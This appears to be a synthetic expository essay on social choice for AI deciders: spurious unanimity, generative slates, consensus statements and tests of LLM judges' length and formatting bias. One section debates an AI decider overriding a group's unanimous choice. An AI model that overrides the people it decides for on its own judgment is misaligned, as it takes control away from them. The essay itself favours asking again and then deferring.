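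The same thing can happen with an office. Suppose Chloe is on leave, and Ana and Ben are considering a new building on a planned tram line. The city hasn't announced the route. If the line passes Ana's home, she gains 9 from the move and Ben loses 11. If it passes Ben's home, he gains 9 and she loses 11. Staying put is worth 0 to both. Ana puts a probability of 0.8 on the route past her home, so she expects

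$$0.8 \times 9 - 0.2 \times 11 = 5.$$

Ben puts a probability of 0.8 on the route past his home, so he also expects to gain 5. Both vote to move, although together they will lose 2 whichever route the city chooses.

That total compares Ana's gains with Ben's losses, and Arrow would have objected to the comparison. But we can find the problem without comparing them. Let $p$ be the probability that the line passes Ana's home. The move is a good bet for Ana only if $9p > 11(1-p)$, or $p$ is above 0.55. It is a good bet for Ben only if $p$ is below 0.45. No single probability makes it a good bet for both, and doubling all of Ben's numbers wouldn't change this. So even a decider that knows nothing about trams can tell that Ana and Ben aren't both right about the odds.

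Spurious agreement isn't rare. In the standard model of rational choice, people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. Mongin shows that if two such people differ at all in the probabilities they assign, and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree spuriously.

### Different reasons and conflicting reasons

One reply is that people often agree for different reasons, and that this is useful because a group would seldom act if it had to agree on its reasons first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the result an *incompletely theorized agreement*. For example, one person might want to protect a rare plant because she thinks we have duties to nature, and another because it might yield a medicine. They can pass a law together without settling which of them has the better theory.

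If Ana wants North for the short commute and Ben wants it for the quiet, their agreement fits Mongin's definition of spurious unanimity, which includes any agreement in which people's reasons differ. But his argument against treating such agreement as binding relies on reasons that pull in opposite directions. Ana and Ben can each accept what the other says, and their two reasons together make a stronger case for North than either does alone, so a decider has no cause to question their agreement.

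Mongin also describes a version of the bridge example in which everyone agrees on the facts. The bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" welcome the first effect and regret the second, the "sentimentalists" feel the reverse, and on balance both groups want the bridge. He thinks even this agreement shouldn't settle whether to build it.

This goes too far, at least for choices about people's own lives. Suppose South has an open-plan floor and a canteen. Ana loves open-plan offices and tolerates canteens, while Ben loves canteens and tolerates open-plan offices. Both prefer South on balance, and both will be pleased with it. It would be bizarre for a decider to refuse them South because they like different things about it. Mongin himself takes seriously a separate principle, that a group should choose an option that makes all its members better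 off. South satisfies that principle, but the building on the tram line can't, because one of them is sure to be worse off after the move.

The important difference is between tastes and beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that people commonly approve of trade based on different tastes because tastes cannot be wrong, but that trade based on incompatible beliefs may show that somebody is mistaken.

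### What it costs to respect every agreement

If a group still insists that its decider follow every unanimous preference, whatever the members' reasons, the decider can't both judge consistently and take everyone into account. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, summarizes an earlier theorem of Mongin's. If the members and the group all weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and the group always follows unanimous preferences, then the group's preferences must match those of a single member, unless all the members share the same beliefs or the same tastes.

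Bets that affect only one person show why. Suppose the decider puts a probability of 0.5 on the route past Ana's home, and Ana can take a bet in which she gains 1 if the line goes there and loses 2 if it doesn't. At her probability of 0.8 she expects to gain 0.4, so she wants the bet, and Ben doesn't care. Under the usual strong form of the Pareto principle, the group must prefer an option that one member prefers and nobody opposes, so the decider has to approve. But at its own probability it expects Ana to lose 0.5, so if it gives her interests any weight, it has to refuse. Other bets of this kind rule out every probability except Ana's 0.8, and bets that affect only Ben rule out every probability except his, which is 0.2. The decider can't use both probabilities, so it must give either Ana's or Ben's interests no weight.

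*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2025) shows that this problem remains even when people nearly agree. Nakamura allows members to be unsure of the probabilities and to find some more plausible than others. The decider must still ignore somebody unless everyone shares at least one most plausible probability. If Ana's most plausible figure is 50 percent and Ben's is 51, the impossibility remains, even if both think many other figures are nearly as plausible. The theorem assumes that each member prefers one outcome to another where everyone else is indifferent between the two, which is true of most offices.

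A ballot on a single question avoids this problem because nobody expects its result to be consistent with other judgments. But people who want a decider to weigh their interests and beliefs consistently across decisions can't also require it to follow every unanimous agreement.

### Investors and trustees

A group's reasoning can contradict its unanimous conclusion. This problem builds on the *discursive dilemma*, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discovered. Three judges may award damages only if the defendant had a duty of care and breached it. One judge accepts both premises, the second accepts only the duty, and the third accepts only the breach. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also concludes that the defendant owes nothing.

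Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, adds a third premise and turns the majority against damages into a unanimous one.

| | Duty of care | Negligence | Negligence caused the damage | Award damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second judge | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third judge | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority on each premise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the premises |

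The panel could avoid this conflict by requiring more than two-thirds support for each premise, but that fails for slightly more complicated questions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe give a grant to anyone who meets at least two of four criteria. All three think an applicant meets the first criterion, and each thinks she meets a different one of the other three. All three therefore think she qualifies, but only the first criterion has a majority. Nehring proves that no choice of voting thresholds fixes this. When there are four or more criteria and an applicant must meet more than one but not all of them, any non-dictatorial method that settles each criterion separately will sometimes overturn a unanimous conclusion.

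He argues that whether the conclusion or the premises should prevail depends on why the members' opinions matter. Suppose two people can invest in a project that returns ten times their money if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One person thinks the events have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and the other thinks 10 and 90, so each gives the project a 9 percent chance, just too low to be worth it. If they average their estimates for each event, they get 50 percent for both, which gives the project a 25 percent chance and makes it an excellent investment.

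If the money is their own, a case of *shared self-interest*, Nehring thinks they should follow their unanimous view and keep it. He assumes that each knows everything the other thinks, so neither has anything left to learn from the other. Investing anyway would mean telling both of them that they are wrong about their own affairs. One can also object to this on the grounds that rational people may disagree, which Nehring calls the pluralist defense of the Pareto principle, or that people have a right to make mistakes with their own money, which he calls the liberal defense.

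If they are trustees who manage money for a child, they have *shared responsibility*, and Nehring thinks both defenses fail. A trustee has no right to make mistakes with somebody else's money. And the 25 percent is the group's estimate, so adopting it doesn't imply that either trustee should have believed it. Nehring acknowledges the odd consequence that either trustee acting alone would be right to refuse an investment that the two should make together.

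The distinction is convincing, but the example is less so. Averaging the estimates to 50 percent for each event makes sense if whichever trustee is right about one event is equally likely to be right or wrong about the other. The project's chance of success under the four combinations of estimates is then 81, 9, 9 or 1 percent, which averages to 25. But if one trustee is simply the better judge, the project has a 9 percent chance whichever of them it is, and they should refuse. So even for trustees, unanimity is evidence, and a decider needs a good argument to set it aside.

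Choosing an office is mostly a matter of shared self-interest, so agreement should carry great weight. If the three colleagues instead sit on a grant panel, their decider may follow the premises, provided they agreed beforehand that the premises would determine the outcome. Nehring leaves open what to do when a group has both an interest and a responsibility, as when its office move would affect a food bank.

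### Narrower versions of the principle

Several economists have tried to limit the Pareto principle to agreements that deserve to bind. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only when all members assign the same probabilities to the events that matter. They prove that, if the members and the decider all weigh outcomes by their probabilities, the decider meets this condition exactly when its values are a weighted sum of the members' values and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. If Ana and Ben get equal weight, the decider assigns each tram route a probability of 0.5. At those probabilities, moving gives each of them an expected loss of 1, so the decider would keep them where they are.

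The *no-betting* condition of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler is more permissive. Members may have different beliefs, as long as there is some single belief under which all of them would favor the option. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) discusses two more conditions from earlier work. The *common-taste* condition applies when members rank all possible outcomes the same way, whatever they believe about the odds. *Exchange Pareto* requires that each member would still favor the option by their own values after adopting any other member's beliefs.

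The conditions lead to different answers about the new building. In the second row of the table, the person whose home the tram passes gains 11 and the other person loses 9. In the third row, both people gain 9 if the tram takes one route and lose 11 if it takes the other, but Ana thinks the good route has a probability of 0.8 and Ben thinks 0.7.

| Must the decider follow the agreement to move? | Same probabilities | Common tastes | Exchange | No betting |
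|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner gains 9, loser loses 11 | No | No | No | No |
| Winner gains 11, loser loses 9 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Same route suits both | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, a shared probability of 0.5 would give both an expected gain of 1, so the no-betting condition applies. The same-probabilities condition looks too cautious in the third row. Ana and Ben want the same thing and both think they will probably get it, so their small disagreement about the odds is no reason to doubt the agreement.

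Members can also agree that they are undecided. Kurata and Nakamura imagine two politicians who compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform brings the first politician 30 and the second −70, and in the other state the numbers are reversed. Both think the probability of the first state could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each can point to a plausible probability at which they would expect to gain 10 from the reform. It would be a mistake to treat this as a shared verdict against the status quo, since the reform leaves the two politicians with a combined loss of 40 in either state.

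The politicians' beliefs are identical here, so shared beliefs don't prevent spurious agreement when those beliefs are vague. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a rule that always respects this kind of agreement must ignore the tastes of all but one member, unless it counts only people who share one exact probability. The problem disappears if the rule applies only where members have common tastes. A decider should therefore be careful with statements like "I'm not convinced we should stay", even when every member writes one.

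A group's agreement on how to decide can also be spurious. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who all accept a two-thirds rule because each camp believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Ana and Ben could likewise agree to let a model decide because each expects a favorable decision.

Nakada and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on such hopes. A rule passes if, however likely each pattern of votes is, at least one member gets her way more than half the time. Suppose nine people use a two-thirds rule, and five of them favor change on every issue, but a different five each time, chosen at random. Change always fails, so each person gets her way only four times in nine on average. Everyone would do better if the group always adopted the opposite of the rule's result. If any pattern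 of votes is possible, the only rules that pass are weighted or unweighted majority rules that never produce a tie.

### When each member knows only half the story

Even people with the same tastes and the same probabilities can agree on the wrong thing. Suppose North has a leak from the roof, the pipes or the foundations. The landlord will repair the roof or the pipes, but a foundation problem would make the building unusable. At first, Ana and Ben both put the chances at 49 percent for the roof, 49 for the pipes and 2 for the foundations. Ana then hears from a roofer that the roof is sound, and Ben hears from a plumber that the pipes are. Each now puts the chance of a foundation problem at about 4 percent, and both still want North.

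All four conditions in the table require the decider to choose North, but anyone who reads both statements can see that the leak must come from the foundations. Averaging the members' beliefs doesn't help, because two beliefs of 4 percent average to 4 percent, while the true answer is 100 percent. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call this problem *complementary ignorance*. They point out that anyone who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the same-probabilities condition already knows enough to combine their information.

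Pivato and Tchouante also argue that working out what a group should believe is a different problem from weighing its members' interests, and that one theorem shouldn't have to solve both. They use one restricted Pareto condition for interests and another for beliefs. This suggests that a decider that reads statements could sensibly start by collecting what the members know about the leak, and only then consider who would gain or lose from each office.

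People rarely give probabilities in written statements. Ana is more likely to write that the tram will obviously come past her house. A model can usually tell that Ben has written the opposite, but it can't calculate from such statements what either of them expects to gain.

### Obey, override or ask again

A decider that finds contradictory reasons behind a unanimous vote can *obey* the vote anyway. The members get what they asked for, and nobody has to trust the model's reading of their reasons. The model might have mistaken a joke for a prediction or treated a passing remark as a decisive reason. Obeying also has a liberal defense. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say that the duelists' agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it. A model allowed to overrule people whenever it thinks they are mistaken could overrule almost any agreement.

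The decider can *override* the vote. The case for this is strongest with the leak, if there is no time to consult anybody. Ana and Ben both want a usable building, and their own evidence shows that North won't be usable, so the decider would be acting on what they know and want. The case is much weaker with the tram. Mongin's argument means the agreement to move no longer binds, but it doesn't support staying. The decider would have to add a judgment of its own, for example that a sure joint loss matters more than the wishes of two adults willing to take the risk.

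The decider can also *reveal the conflict and ask again*. In Mongin's example, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing what the other drew. Each is then asked whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew white will answer "odd", because the other person probably drew black. An observer who hears "odd" from both can infer that both drew white, so the number is even. If the two people hear each other's answers, they can infer this too and will correctly agree on "even". Mongin suspects that more complicated cases could take many rounds of answers. Exchanging reasons is faster, since "I drew a white ball" settles the question at once, and a decider that has the statements can pass the reasons on.

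In the tram example, asking again might reveal that Ben has seen the planning application and Ana has only heard a rumor. Asking again also lets them bargain. If the winner gains 11 and the loser loses 9, both in money, they can agree that the winner will pay the loser 10, so that each gains 1 for certain. If the winner gains only 9, no payment can leave both better off, and they would probably realize while trying to agree on one that they are betting against each other.

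Asking again takes time, and it may expose what a member told the decider in confidence. Ben might not want Ana to know why he is so keen to leave the neighborhood. The decider can sometimes describe the conflict without saying who wrote what, though not in a group of two. Some people will also defend their prediction more stubbornly once they know a colleague disagrees.

Still, for decisions about the members' own lives, a decider should normally ask once more and then follow their answer. It could ask, "You both want to move, but you expect the tram to take different routes. Do you still want to?" If Ana and Ben say yes, each knows what the other expects, and overriding them would be the paternalism that Nehring describes. Trustees who repeat their answer have a weaker claim to be obeyed, because the child who would bear the loss had no part in the agreement.

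## Choosing a standard when the options are not fixed in advance

In every decision so far, somebody had already listed the options. But a group often has to agree on a text. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have moved and now need a written policy on working from home. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives $10^{60}$ strings of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but far more sensible policies remain than anyone could rank.

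The classical axioms still make sense here, but they are hard to check. The Pareto principle rules out a policy if everyone prefers another, so to be sure of satisfying it, a group has to search all the policies it could have written. Perhaps none would pass, because some small rewording might always please everyone slightly more. Neutrality causes a different problem because it requires a rule to treat all options alike. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that such a rule has to give equal weight to every option, including the endless texts that nobody wants. If 99 voters like only one option and the last voter likes only another, those two make up a vanishing share of the possibilities, and some rules may choose an option that nobody likes.

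The axioms also don't restrict who writes the drafts. Suppose the three colleagues rank drafts $x$, $y$ and $z$ in the cycle from the first section, so that majorities prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Whoever decides which two drafts go to a vote can then get any of the three adopted, even though each vote would satisfy all of May's conditions. If a model writes the drafts, it has this power, which political scientists call *agenda control*.

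### A slate that represents everyone

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model both to write new options and to predict what people would think of them. Their task is to condense many free-text opinions into a *slate* of $k$ statements that represents the group proportionally. They put two kinds of question to the model:

- A *discriminative query* asks how member $i$ would rate a statement $\alpha$. The correct answer is $u_i(\alpha)$, the rating she would really give.
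- A *generative query* names a set of members and a number $r$, and asks for the statement whose $r$-th highest rating among those members is as high as possible. With $r = 1$, the statement only has to delight one person. If $r$ is the size of the set, it has to be as acceptable as possible to the person who likes it least.

In a group of $n$ members, each of the $k$ statements on the slate should represent $n/k$ members. The process therefore requests the statement with the best $(n/k)$-th highest rating, adds it to the slate, and sets aside the $n/k$ members who rate it highest. It repeats this with the remaining members until the slate is full.

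Suppose the office has grown to six people who want two statements about working from home, so each statement should represent three of them. The model could write any statement, but three are enough to show how the process works. The ratings run from 0 to 6.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ema | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone should choose where they work" | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
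| "Everyone should come in three days a week" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| "We should be flexible and considerate" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The statements' third-highest ratings are 5, 4 and 3, so free choice goes on the slate, and the process sets Ana, Ben and Chloe aside. Among Dev, Ema and Finn, the third-highest ratings are 0, 4 and 3, so the statement about three days a week joins it. Everyone rates at least one statement on the slate 4 or higher.

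The guarantee is called *balanced justified representation*. A slate satisfies it if we can match every member $i$ to a statement $\omega(i)$ on the slate, with $n/k$ members per statement (rounded up or down), so that no coalition $S$ of at least $n/k$ members has a statement $\alpha$ and a threshold $\theta$ with

$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

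If a coalition is big enough to deserve a statement, and there is one that all its members would rate at least $\theta$, then at least one of them must be matched to a statement they rate at least $\theta$. A slate with free choice and "flexible and considerate" fails this requirement. However we match people to those two statements, Dev, Ema and Finn each rate theirs 3 or less, and all three would rate the missing statement at least 4.

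Fish and colleagues prove that their process always satisfies this condition if the model answers both kinds of query perfectly. The guarantee covers every possible statement, including those that nobody has written. Fish and colleagues agree that treating participants symmetrically is not enough. Their condition also addresses the earlier objection that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everybody, because a slate written without reading anyone's opinion would violate the condition in some groups.

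However, a slate describes a group's opinions without making a decision. If the six colleagues need a single policy, $k = 1$ and the process becomes the worst-off rule, which picks "flexible and considerate". The guarantee also becomes very weak, because only a coalition of the whole group is big enough to object.

In a pilot, 100 US residents wrote about abortion, and the process used GPT-4o to turn their opinions into five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and twenty were matched to each one. Of these 100 people, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But 78 people said the same about five statements that GPT-4o wrote in response to a single prompt, so the full process did only slightly better. Neither slate came close to a violation when the researchers tested it against the other's statements. A violation needs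 a coalition of twenty, and the largest they found had five members for the process's slate and nine for the single prompt's.

Large groups are also difficult because a model can read only so much at once. With five statements and 1,000 members, no process can guarantee representation if each generative query covers at most 160 people. Fish and colleagues prove this using rather contrived preferences, in which every small set of people has a statement that nobody else likes. If preferences are more regular than that, queries about random samples are enough, and the samples don't have to grow with the population.

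### What wrong predictions do to the guarantee

One wrong prediction can break the guarantee in the office example. Suppose the model predicts that Finn would rate the three-day rule 2 instead of 4. It then chooses "flexible and considerate" as the statement to satisfy Dev, Ema and Finn, which produces the failing slate.

In a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how much of the guarantee still holds under such errors. They allow predicted ratings to be off by up to $\beta$. A generated statement may fall short of the best one in three ways: it may have only a fraction $\gamma$ of the supporters, its supporters may like it less by up to $\delta$, and it may have been compared only with statements that use at most a fraction $\mu$ of the allowed length. A coalition can then have a valid complaint about the slate only if it is at least $1/(\gamma\mu)$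 times the size that proportionality requires and its members are missing out by more than $2\beta + \delta$.

On a scale from 1 to 6, with allowances of $\beta = \delta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\mu = 1$, the guarantee protects only coalitions that are 25 percent larger than before and whose members would each gain at least four points. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other process can improve on the $2\beta + \delta$ term, so reducing it would require better predictions.

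$\beta$ is also hard to determine. In the abortion study, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. But $\beta$ is a limit on the largest error for any person and any statement, which can't be calculated from the average.

The paper also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word budget, so that a tenth of the members control a tenth of the words. Suppose nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite. A slate with one short statement for each side includes both views but makes the group look evenly split. The budgeted condition requires the majority's view to fill nine tenths of the words.

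Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They checked each slate against 100 other statements. Between 5 and 19 percent of these exposed a violation, compared with 13 to 68 percent for simpler methods. But GPT-4o also supplied the ratings for this check, after reasoning step by step. Its ratings correlated fairly weakly with the quicker predictions the system used. The weak correlation makes the check more independent but also suggests that at least one set of predictions is poor.

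### One text for the whole group

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes a single statement for a group. It samples 16 drafts from a language model, predicts how each member would rank them, and keeps the winner under the Schulze voting rule. It does this four times. The members themselves then rank the four winners, and the same rule picks the final statement.

Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, criticize methods like this for giving the model a new form of agenda control. Members can vote only on what the model chose to write, even if the vote itself is fair. They also object to the generative query, which asks the model for the best statement and assumes that the result is the best one. In both cases the model decides how to interpret the goal and which parts of people's opinions to emphasize,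 and nobody can see how it does so.

Work by Fish and colleagues gives this complaint some support. When they put the whole generative query into one prompt, GPT-4o's statements did not vary enough with the number $r$. They instead used a clustering method to find like-minded members, and asked the model only to write a statement for each cluster.

Blair and Larson want fairness to guide how the text is written. They give each member a stand-in, a language model prompted with that member's opinion, and record the probability that it writes each next word or piece of a word. A text's value to a member is the probability that her stand-in would write it. In their example, one person wants solar energy and the other wants nuclear. The probability of "invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio" is 0.56 for the solar supporter's stand-in and 0.63 for the nuclear supporter's. For "go nuclear",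 the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.60.

For a single text they use *egalitarian welfare*, which is the worst-off rule applied to these values. It chooses the diverse portfolio, whose lower value is 0.56. For a lottery over texts, they use the *core*, an idea from the theory of coalitions. A lottery $p$ is in the core if there are no coalition $S$ and alternative lottery $p'$ such that

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(p') \ge U_i(p) \quad \text{for every } i \in S,$$

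with a strict inequality for at least one member, where $U_i$ is member $i$'s expected value. A third of the group, for instance, may ask what it could achieve with a third of the probability.

Suppose Ana and Ben value one policy at 1 and another at 0, and Chloe values them the other way round. Chloe could secure an expected value of 1/3 with her third of the probability, and Ana and Ben could each secure 2/3 by pooling theirs. The only lottery in the core therefore gives Chloe's policy a probability of 1/3, which is the same as picking one of the three ballots at random. Now add a compromise that all three value at 0.9. Everyone prefers it to the lottery, so the lottery is no longer in the core, but choosing the compromise for certain is. The core therefore protects minorities without requiring a lottery when a good compromise exists.

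Blair and Larson find such a lottery by maximizing the product of the members' expected values. They have no comparable guarantee for a single text, so they search for a good text step by step, keeping the few most promising beginnings. They scored each text by how unlikely it was under the stand-in that gave it the lowest probability, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
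| Step-by-step search that keeps four beginnings | 2.87 |
| Search that looks four steps ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four ordinary drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine's procedure, run on the same small model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The gap between 2.87 and 15.69 is less impressive than it looks, because it may reflect the phrasing of the original Habermas Machine's texts, which a different model wrote and which may be unfamiliar to the stand-ins. The comparison with 9.67 is fairer, but the researchers used the same kind of score to guide the search and to judge its results. They also found only a fairly low correlation between the stand-ins' probabilities and people's ratings. Blair and Larson themselves say that groups should treat the texts as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

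Their method doesn't remove agenda control either. A language model proposes the few continuations that the search considers at each step, and the core guarantee covers only texts built from those. They compare this to an election, which people judge by the candidates who ran. But if the model never proposes the words that Chloe needs, the search can't consider the text she wants.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

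Chooi and colleagues have a different objection to the Habermas Machine. Its Schulze rule follows majorities, so it can override 49 percent of a group to satisfy 51 percent, even though the machine is meant to find common ground. They propose a standard that gives every coalition veto power in proportion to its size.

They assume that drafts come from some source that produces each with a certain probability, such as a language model. A coalition $T$ blocks a draft $a$ if all its members prefer every draft in some set $S$ to $a$, and

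$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu(S)$ is the probability that the source produces a draft in $S$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, a coalition of 30 percent can block a draft if its members agree that more than 70 percent of what the source produces is better. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes blocking harder. A draft's *critical epsilon* is the smallest $\varepsilon \ge 0$ at which nobody can block it, so lower values mean more common ground.

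Suppose a model gives Ana, Ben and Chloe ten equally likely drafts. Chloe is a third of the group, so she can block a draft if she prefers more than two thirds of the drafts to it. She can therefore block the three she ranks lowest. If the group picks the one she ranks last, she prefers 90 percent of the drafts to it, and the critical epsilon is at least 0.9 − 0.67 = 0.23.

Two classical conditions are special cases when $\varepsilon = 0$. The whole group can block a draft if everyone prefers another draft that the source might produce, which is the Pareto principle. With just two equally likely drafts, a coalition can block one of them exactly when it is a majority. The size a coalition needs depends on the drafts' probabilities. If a model writes neutral summaries 99 percent of the time and otherwise insults a minority, even 2 percent of the group can block the insult. Under the Schulze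 rule, a slight majority that enjoys the insult could get it adopted if everyone regards the neutral summaries as interchangeable.

Whoever chooses the source of the options decides how much power each coalition has. Chooi and colleagues say the group's members must find the source broadly acceptable. One approach is to pick a member at random, have the model write an option from her point of view, and repeat.

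The researchers tested this standard on 100 simulated voters, with 100 statements per topic. Each method had access to only 20 voters and 20 statements. They compared *veto by consumption* (VBC), a voting rule in which all voters wear down their least favorite remaining options at the same speed until one is left, with a GPT model that wrote its own statement from varying amounts of information. They then repeated the comparison with conservative voters only. The table shows average critical epsilons for two of the six topics.

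| | Abortion, all voters | Abortion, conservatives | Trust in institutions, all voters | Trust in institutions, conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBC | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | 0.0000 |
| GPT, topic only | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0200 | 0.0220 |
| GPT, topic and statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0238 | 0.0305 |
| GPT, topic, statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0095 | 0.0048 |
| GPT, topic and descriptions of voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0105 | 0.0010 |
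| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 | 0.0072 | 0.0330 |

With a mixed population, GPT's statements on abortion were nearly as good as VBC's choices and better than those of the Schulze rule, which averaged 0.0108. With conservative voters, GPT did far worse. A value of 0.28 would arise, for example, if 60 percent of the voters agreed that the same 68 percent of the statements were better. Even when GPT had the same statements and rankings as VBC, its own statement was worse than one picked at random from those written for the voters. Chooi and colleagues had expected this poor performance because developers train such models to suit the general population. This result is the best evidence here that agenda control by a model matters, since GPT seems to have aimed for the same common ground even when the group changed.

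VBC has an advantage in this comparison because it is designed to find statements that score well by this measure. The voters were also simulated by another GPT model, which ranked the statements on behalf of invented people. The experiment therefore shows how the methods perform when the rankings are correct, but not whether a model would rank the statements as real people do.

### Whose preferences does the model get wrong?

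Like May, all these researchers state a condition and look for a procedure that meets it, but their conditions are about coalitions and vetoes instead of relabeled ballots. This seems the right response to an open list of options. The difficulty is that most of these procedures start from a model's guesses about what people would say, whereas May's theorem starts from votes people have cast.

Models can guess people's ratings well. In the abortion study, GPT-4o correctly ordered 86.7 percent of the pairs of ratings that differed. But the participants had spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey, and the model could also see how each of them had rated four other statements. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave models only one opinion from each person and had them judge how well a summary reflected it. Their judgments never correlated above 0.4 with the person's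 own. Blair and Larson likewise found that their stand-ins matched people's ratings better when they saw more of each person's opinion. An AI that decides from two lines per colleague is closer to the conditions that gave the weaker results.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well minorities are represented, and the new conditions are meant to protect minorities. The same 2025 study had 18 models summarize 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers trained a separate model on human ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each opinion. Scores were lower for people who thought their view differed from most Americans', by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The larger gap is about as big as the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models. Opinions with unusual content also scored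 lower, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, although these mostly came from people outside the first group. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap almost vanished.

These were summaries, not decisions, and the scores are themselves predictions. Still, if models tend to miss unusual views, they could also mispredict what people with those views want, and the guarantee would then fail more often for Finn than for Ana.

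A group can rely less on predictions by asking people directly. Three colleagues with ten drafts could take turns striking out their least favorite until each has struck three, and nobody would rank the remaining draft in their bottom three. A model may still have written the drafts, but it doesn't have to predict anything.

For slates, Fish and colleagues suggest a "trust, but verify" vote. Participants rate the finished slate along with statements other participants have written, and the group adopts the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation. The vote would have caught the mistake about Finn if he, Dev or Ema had written down the three-day rule. It can't catch a violation that involves a statement nobody thought of.

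## Checking whether influence comes from reasons or from presentation

A group can agree on its standards and still not know whether the model deciding for it follows them. Suppose Ana writes two polished pages about her commute, Chloe writes one line about the lift, and the model chooses North. The model may have chosen North because Ana gave a good reason, or because it gives more weight to long, polished writing. It can cite the commute in either case, so its explanation doesn't settle the question. Anyone who can run the model can test this by shortening Ana's pages without changing her reasons and checking whether the answer changes.

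### The procedure

1. List the admissible grounds. Everything else is presentation, which usually includes length, fluency and tone.
2. Write pairs of cases that differ only in an inadmissible feature. The choice should stay the same.
3. Write pairs that differ only in an admissible ground, and note beforehand which way the choice should move.
4. Run identical prompts again, to measure how often the choice changes for no reason at all.

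The list has to come first because it determines what counts as presentation. The difference between "I would hate North" and "I'd rather not work in North" counts as a reason unless the group has excluded strength of feeling, in which case it is only a difference in tone.

Both kinds of pair come from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which adapts them to language software, calls the first an *invariance test* and the second a *directional expectation test*. The tester can use either without knowing which office is right, as long as they know how the answers to the two versions of a case should be related.

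It is hard to change only the presentation of a statement. If the tester expands Ana's short statement to a full page, the longer version may mention that she gets home after her children's bedtime, which is a new reason. Someone other than the writer should therefore list the admissible facts in both versions and discard the pair if the lists differ. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports a similar check on 500 pairs in which a model had changed the length or tone of an answer. Three graduate students rated each pair on whether the facts and logic were unchanged.

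### Why the choice also has to move

A decider that ignores everybody passes every test of the first kind. The table shows this for the original office case, in which Ana and Ben want North and Chloe can't use it. In the first test, Ana's statement becomes the longest without gaining any facts. In the second, North gets a lift, which removes the reason for overriding the majority.

| Decider | Original choice | Ana's statement padded (should not change) | North has a lift (should change to North) |
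|---|---|---|---|
| Always names South | South | South | South (fails) |
| Counts votes only | North | North | North (fails) |
| Follows the longest statement, at first Chloe's | South | North (fails) | South (fails) |
| Follows the majority unless a member can't use the office | South | South | North |

The second decider gives the right answer once North has a lift, but it fails because the lift didn't affect its choice. It made the same choice in the original case, where that choice was wrong.

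*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used both kinds of pair to test five models that choose the better of two chatbot answers. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge should have called a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer had lost real content, and all five models preferred the complete one 88 to 100 percent of the time. The three models that favored padding could therefore recognize substance too. These pairs were also needed to interpret GPT-4o's result, because a near-neutral score on the first 50 pairs does not show that a model is reading the answers.

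Formatting mattered even more. In a sample of 30 pairs of answers with the same content, four of the five models chose the version with headings and bullet points over the one in plain prose 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two human readers chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time. A colleague who types her statement on a phone might do badly just because it lacks formatting.

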